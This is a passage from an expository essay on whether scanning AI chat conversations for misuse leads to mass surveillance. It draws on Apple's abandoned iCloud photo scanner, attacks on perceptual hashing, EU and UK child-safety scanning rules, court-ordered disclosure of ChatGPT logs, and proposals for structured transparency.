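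De Mello Barreto concludes that general monitoring could be constitutionally suspect but that a narrower system might survive. One model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records. An equivalent for AI might limit monitoring to defined signs of catastrophic misuse, prohibit bulk transfers of unflagged conversations and require records to be deleted after a set time. The analogy is imperfect because a list of payments usually reveals less than the full text of a person's questions.

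Others might prefer to copy the CSAM rule and require providers to report only the dangerous misuse they happen to find. This is constitutionally safer, but it gives companies a reason not to look, since a provider that can't read its users' conversations would have nothing to report. De Mello Barreto compares this to WhatsApp, where encryption prevents Meta from finding the kinds of images it reports from public Facebook feeds. The rule would also need a clear definition of what providers must report. Reviewers can examine "apparent CSAM" directly, but to identify an "apparent plan to kill" they have to predict what someone will do.

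### Pressure to watch more and keep less

Lawsuits give providers another reason to monitor. OpenAI faces several over Tumbler Ridge, and state attorneys general have sued it over harm to users. A company that has read a dangerous conversation will find it hard to argue that it had no warning. It could respond by reporting more cases, or by reading fewer conversations so that it knows less. Its choice would depend partly on whether courts decide that a company can also be liable for failing to monitor.

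Rules on suicide risk can require detection without requiring disclosure. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing social relationship. Their operators must have a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made, without personal information about users. Software inside an enclave could do both by showing the user a crisis line and counting the referral. A rule that required the operator to alert a parent or the police would also require a way to identify the user.

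Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, requires companies to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. A provider that stores every conversation in case one proves useful would struggle to meet that standard. But the regulation also limits fully automated decisions that have serious effects. When a contract or the user's consent permits such a decision, the user can ask for a person to intervene. A user contesting an automated ban may therefore need an employee to read the conversation that privacy rules would otherwise protect.

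Courts can also order companies to hand over stored chats for reasons unrelated to misuse. In The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, OpenAI had to preserve newly deleted chats until September 2025. Two months later, a magistrate judge ordered the company to remove identifying details from 20 million sampled ChatGPT conversations and give them to the news organisations suing it. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users who had written those conversations weren't parties to the case, and the plaintiffs wanted the chats as evidence about copyright.

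## Whether the ability to scan leads to mass surveillance

The news organisations could obtain those 20 million conversations for their copyright dispute because OpenAI had stored them for other purposes. Critics of scanning argue that filters will also be repurposed, because once a company can search everyone's text for bomb-making, somebody will eventually make it search for something else.

### The argument that it does

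Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, give the fullest version of this argument. The 14 researchers, who include inventors of modern encryption, were writing about client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or computer checks content before the device encrypts or sends it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A system that can search everyone's content for one thing can search it for another.
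2. Changing the target is cheap, and users can't see the change.
3. Governments will demand changes, and companies will often comply.
4. In the meantime, people who know that software may search their words censor themselves.

Someone could reuse a scanning system for another purpose. Image-matching software compares the fingerprints of pictures against a list, with no information about why each picture is listed. Eric Rescorla pointed out on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that Apple could have used its planned scanner to find everyone with a copy of a certain digital artwork by adding it to the list. Extending the search to text takes more work, but a software update could do it.

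Users would struggle to notice a change to the lists of child abuse images because the lists are secret. The matching software can also have a hidden second purpose. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a fingerprint function that matched copies of known images and also recognised one chosen person's face (*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*). Adding one illegal-looking image to the list switched on the face recognition. An auditor who looked only at the list would probably find nothing odd.

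Abelson and colleagues noted that the EU, the UK and Australia already had laws that let them make companies use existing scanners to look for other material. They expected courts to demand searches for intimate images shared without consent, and copyright owners to make similar demands later. They also expected searches for political activists and LGBTQ+ content in authoritarian countries. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. They argued that this cost discourages police from listening to people they have little reason to suspect, and that scanning every device would remove most of it.

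People can censor themselves even if no government widens the search, because they only have to think that someone might be watching. But the evidence that filters cause self-censorship is thin. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026) describes interviews with people whom the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had watched. Decades later, they still chose every word carefully. The Stasi, however, recruited people's relatives as informers and used its files to isolate and destroy possible opponents, so the interviews can't show how much people hold back from a chatbot whose filter only refuses requests. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) raises nearly the opposite worry, that many small intrusions gradually condition a society to being watched. If that is right, a lack of complaints about scanning doesn't show that it is harmless.

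### Apple's plan to check photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a scanner with unusually strict limits. It would check photos that users uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and no others. Apple (2021) described the design in a review of its security:

1. Child safety organisations under at least two different governments supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple keeps only those that organisations under different governments have submitted independently, and builds them into its operating system in encrypted form.
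2. When a user uploads a photo, the phone calculates its fingerprint with a function called NeuralHash and compares it with the list. The encryption prevents the phone from learning the result.
3. The phone attaches an encrypted voucher to the photo, containing the result and a reduced copy of the picture.
4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches. The phone adds some fake vouchers so that Apple can't count the matches below it.
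5. A second fingerprint function checks the matches, and then an Apple employee looks at the reduced copies. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it.

When Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million lawful photos, it produced three false matches. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate about 33 times higher, one in a million, and set the threshold so that any given account would have less than a one in a trillion chance of a false flag. If a library has *N* photos and false matches are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *N*/1,000,000. The chance of at least 30 is then the sum, over every *k* from 30 upwards, of

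*e*^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!.

By this formula, a threshold of 30 meets Apple's target for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

That calculation covers accidental matches but not deliberate ones. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and tried to alter 10,000 ordinary photos to match the fingerprints of dog pictures, which stood in for Apple's secret list. They succeeded with about 90% of the photos, often with changes that were hard to see. An attacker could send such pictures to an innocent person, or a government could alter protest images that its opponents were likely to save. Apple's reviewer should notice that the pictures didn't show abuse, but would still have seen them.

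The scanner was also easy to evade. Abelson and colleagues cite tests in which researchers used nearly invisible changes to hide 99.9% of images from functions similar to the scanner's. A scanner could therefore miss offenders who took precautions while still searching everyone else.

Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, so users could confirm their phones had the official version, and to let auditors check how it compiled the list. It also promised to refuse any request to add other images. Abelson and colleagues replied that Apple could abandon the two-government rule under pressure, and that allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same image. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

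Apple delayed the scanner and dropped it in December 2022. The Heat Initiative, a child safety group, asked it to reconsider, arguing that finding these pictures respects survivors' privacy. In its reply, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create a desire to search other messages and kinds of content. Apple also worried about giving data thieves new ways to break in, and about other companies' scanners having flagged parents for innocent pictures of their babies.

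The scanner never ran, so nobody knows what governments would have asked Apple to do with it. Apple also benefits commercially from a reputation for privacy. Still, Apple had concluded within two years that it couldn't reassure users with the limits it had designed.

### Scanning messages in the EU and the UK

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order services to search messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, for child abuse material. Opponents call it Chat Control. Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), so client-side scanning should also fall outside the law.

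EU lawmakers still disagree about the scanning of unencrypted messages. Temporary rules, first adopted in 2021, let services search these messages voluntarily for child abuse material. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that a new version, adopted in July 2026, lasts until April 3, 2028. For the permanent law, at least nine governments want to let services look for known images, new images and grooming (an adult approaching a child online for sexual abuse). The European Parliament wants searches only for known images and only of particular users. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament also insists on a judge's approval.

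Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that the sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on scanning. In November a leaked German cable described a plan by Ireland, which was leading the talks for the member states, to involve the leaders of the Parliament's political groups because the Parliament's negotiators were too "hardline". Ireland denied having contacted the leaders.

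*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account, reports that nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that important points were still open on December 2. The next round is due on December 8, and if it fails, the temporary rules will stay in force.

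Four years of negotiation have so far narrowed the proposal on encryption, which is not what we would expect from the scope-creep argument. But the EU has renewed a temporary permission well beyond its original term, and many governments want to extend the permanent rules from known pictures to grooming, which software can detect only by analysing the meaning of a conversation.

In the UK, section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require services to use approved technology to find child abuse content, even in private messages. But on November 16, 2026, Ofcom said it had no power to regulate devices and left client-side scanning out of its new rules (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). If Parliament approves them, the rules will take effect in February 2027. Large platforms will then have to look for child abuse images,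 including previously unidentified ones, but only in content that users share publicly. In encrypted services, platforms may judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms.

Ofcom is also acting against one of the targets that Abelson and colleagues predicted. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. This widens the scope, but it is different from a secret search for dissidents, since Ofcom announced it publicly and many people would welcome it.

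Ofcom still faces pressure to go further. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, notes that the act's supporters accuse Ofcom of reading it too narrowly and enforcing it too timidly. Ofcom told a parliamentary committee that it must consult, rely on robust evidence and take account of human rights law. These duties slow any widening of the rules, and the supporters object to that delay.

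### Systems that spread and systems that stayed narrow

Abelson and colleagues' clearest example of a scanner with a political target is Green Dam, which China required on all PCs sold there from 2009. It was presented as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam shows that a scanner's stated purpose can be false. It is weaker evidence that scanners built for a legitimate purpose are later used for surveillance, because the government may have intended the political search from the start.

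A British case fits the argument better. In 2004 the telecommunications company BT introduced Cleanfeed to block web pages containing child abuse images. In 2011 the High Court extended the technology's use to copyright by ordering BT to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge noted that BT would only be using technology it already had. But the order covered only blocking and did not require BT to report people who tried to visit the site.

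Governments can also widen surveillance by reinterpreting a law. Abelson and colleagues cite the USA PATRIOT Act, which American officials interpreted as allowing them to collect domestic phone records in bulk. They also cite a 2006 EU directive that required companies to keep communications data. The EU's highest court did not strike it down until 2014.

Other systems have built-in limits. Abelson and colleagues cite speed cameras that detect only speeding vehicles at one location, photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes, and police wiretap connections that can handle only a few taps at once. Few people would gain from retargeting a banknote detector, and it doesn't need to report to anyone. With limited wiretap capacity, police have to choose whom to listen to.

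These cases can't establish how often scanning systems expand to new targets. Governments may have kept some expansions secret, and systems that keep their original target, such as photocopiers that look only for banknotes, don't make the news. The cases do suggest that a change of target is a realistic risk even in a democracy, and that a system with no way to report people does less harm when its target changes.

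### The argument that scanning can stay limited

People who doubt that scanning leads to mass surveillance generally accept that someone could retarget a scanner. They argue that surveillance takes more than the ability to search text. It also depends on what the system looks for, what it keeps, whether it links the results to a person and who receives them, and designers can limit each of these.

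Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) develop this idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog. The dog can show whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing anything else in it, whereas a guard who opens the bag sees everything.

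Trask and colleagues give three reasons this is hard to achieve with ordinary methods. Once someone has a copy of information, the person who shared it can no longer control its use. It is often impossible to share one fact without revealing others, as when a surveillance video shows everyone who walked past. And an inspector who checks for abuse has to see the sensitive information too, so someone also has to oversee the inspector.

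They divide the solution into five parts, which could apply to a misuse filter as follows:

- **Input privacy:** software processes the request without its operator being able to read it, for example in an enclave.
- **Output privacy:** the result, such as a category and a severity, doesn't let the recipient work out what the user wrote.
- **Input verification:** the system can confirm something about the request, such as that it came from an approved customer, without learning more.
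- **Output verification:** outsiders can confirm that the agreed filter produced the result.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the arrangement without the agreement of those it affects.

In 2020 Trask and colleagues predicted that companies would find it harder to justify demanding a copy of people's data to provide a service. Anthropic's move from its 30-day storage rule to EFS in 2026 roughly matched that prediction.

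Garfinkel, one of the co-authors, had argued in a 2018 talk that too little surveillance can also lead to catastrophe, and that technology might increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks. AI Prospects' *Security without Dystopia* applies this idea to more recent fears. It warns that bioterrorism and out-of-control AI systems are prompting calls for national and global monitoring, and presents structured transparency as an alternative to choosing between surveillance and insecurity. In *Rethinking Privacy*, Simon objects to the way many liberals talk about surveillance, and notes that "eyes on the street" can also be reassuring.

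Levy and Robinson (2022) answer the scope-creep argument in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. They held senior technical posts in the UK's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agencies, but were not stating government policy. They propose that child protection groups around the world agree on one list of known abuse images. The groups would use cryptography to vouch for the list publicly, and auditors would check it in private. Levy and Robinson think the legal and political problems are harder than the technical ones, but that both can be solved.

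They also describe a scanner that doesn't report anyone. A language model on a child's phone would look for signs of grooming, warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation. Nothing would leave the phone unless the child agreed. Changing this system to look for other content would achieve little unless someone also gave it a way to send reports without the child's agreement.

Levy and Robinson explain what society loses without scanning. In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC, the American clearing house, and passed 20,038 to local police. That year, police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and protected more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that they can't show how many of those results came from the reports.

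They doubt that police could do much with a warning that contains no content, since an unexplained prediction that someone is "probably involved in something dodgy" wouldn't justify an arrest. A system like PSP sends out only a category and a severity. That makes its signal a poor tool for persecuting people through the courts, but it also means that police who receive one will probably want the conversation as well.

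The comparison with a dog also has a weakness, because teaching a dog to find something new takes months and each dog can sniff only so many bags, while a company can retarget a classifier and install it everywhere in one update. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are "morally agnostic", since a company could use them to manipulate people while keeping the data perfectly private. People still have to choose which rules the tools enforce.

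### Whether the limits hold

The two sides agree on much of the technology but disagree about whether the limits on scanning would hold if a government was determined to remove them. Abelson and colleagues conclude that if client-side scanning became common, "the only protection would lie in the law", which they consider very dangerous. Levy and Robinson expect that institutions can prevent improper additions to the list of material being scanned for.

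A simple model can make this disagreement more precise. Suppose that in any year there is a chance *a* that pressure widens a narrow system, and a chance *b* that courts or voters narrow a system that has widened. In the long run, the share of years in which the system is too wide is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 5% and correcting an expansion takes eight years on average, as it did with the EU directive, then *b* is 12.5% and the share is about 29%. Technical limits that reduced *a* to 1% would lower the share to about 7%. The values of *a* are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* gives a reason to expect a low *b*. It argues that governments' ability to gather information now grows in quick steps, while the institutions that should correct the balance respond late and only partly.

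AI providers have already faced this kind of pressure. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reconsider a year of flagged messages. OpenAI could do so only because it still had them.

Limits therefore differ in how much a government or company could undo, and how easily:

| Limit | What it takes to remove it | What stays protected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The provider deletes text at once | A change of settings, or a court order to keep new text | Everything already deleted |
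| The filter blocks but can't report | A new channel to the outside and a way to identify users | Earlier blocked requests, if nobody recorded them |
| Someone else holds the keys | The key holder's cooperation, new software or an attack on the hardware | Stored text whose keys the holder has destroyed or refuses to give up |
| Users have anonymous credentials | A new system that identifies them | Earlier requests, unless their wording or timing reveals the author |
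| Outsiders can verify the software | An update that outsiders can see, or an end to verification | Nothing directly, but users get a warning |
| The provider promises what it will look for, read or report | A new policy | Nothing |

Deletion is the only one of these that nobody can reverse for past conversations. It protects future ones much less, because a court can order a company to stop deleting, as happened to OpenAI in The New York Times's lawsuit. That order exempted customers with zero data retention (ZDR), but a different one could presumably have required OpenAI to start storing their text.

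Adding a reporting channel where none exists is harder to do quietly, especially in an enclave whose software outsiders can inspect. Engineers would have to build the channel, link requests to accounts and publish the new version's fingerprint. A government could still order all of this, but the company would have time to challenge the order, and users would have a chance to leave. Public verification also depends on someone checking, which may not happen, since sections of Meta's log appear to be unused.

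Keys held by a customer protect well against a provider that changes its mind, but less well against a government that has power over the customer or can order the provider to copy text while the model is answering.

Promises are the easiest limits to remove, and providers rely on them for some of the most important decisions. Company policy usually determines which categories a filter covers, how severe a case has to be before an employee reads it, and when the company calls the police. Apple's promise to refuse government requests was also a matter of policy. A law can make such promises more durable, for instance by requiring a judge's approval before anyone outside the company receives a conversation, but the parliament that passed the law can later repeal it.

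### What changes for AI chat

Abelson and colleagues mainly object to moving searches from a company's servers to a person's own device. That objection doesn't apply to an ordinary AI chat service, whose servers already process every word. Removing the filter wouldn't remove the ability to search, since the company could add another one the next day. The filter does add a working classifier, staff who handle its flags and perhaps an established route to the police. These make surveillance easier to begin, but a government that wanted it could order a company to set them up.

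Cost is mostly no longer a barrier to mass surveillance. At the 2024 running cost of Anthropic's Clio system, software could read and sort about 240 million conversations for the price of one average American wiretap.

Language models have also removed a technical barrier to mass surveillance. In 2021 Abelson and colleagues described how Europol, the EU's police agency, searched text for some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. They expected that using such a list on everyone's messages would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. A language model can usually distinguish a hunter from an arms dealer, which makes it a fairer filter for weapons. The same ability would make it much better than a word list at finding people who criticise the government, because they may not use any particular word.

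A filter that judges meaning is easier to retarget than one that looks for copies of known files. A government needs a protest picture before it can search for copies of it. With a classifier like Anthropic's, it would only have to add a few sentences to the written list of forbidden content and retrain, and the new filter would also catch messages written after the change.

However, an AI provider can allow more public scrutiny of its filter than a service that looks for child abuse images can. The provider can publish its definitions of misuse, whereas the public can't inspect a list of illegal pictures. Researchers can also legally write and share the political messages they need to test the provider's filter.

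Sealed services such as Incognito Chat are closer to the case that worried Abelson and colleagues, who suggest treating any system meant to be a private space as if it were the user's own device, wherever the computer is located. By that standard, a filter that only refuses requests inside the enclave is a limited intrusion, because nobody else learns the result. If Meta let the filter send out warnings about users, the service would gain an ability to monitor private conversations that it is currently designed not to have.
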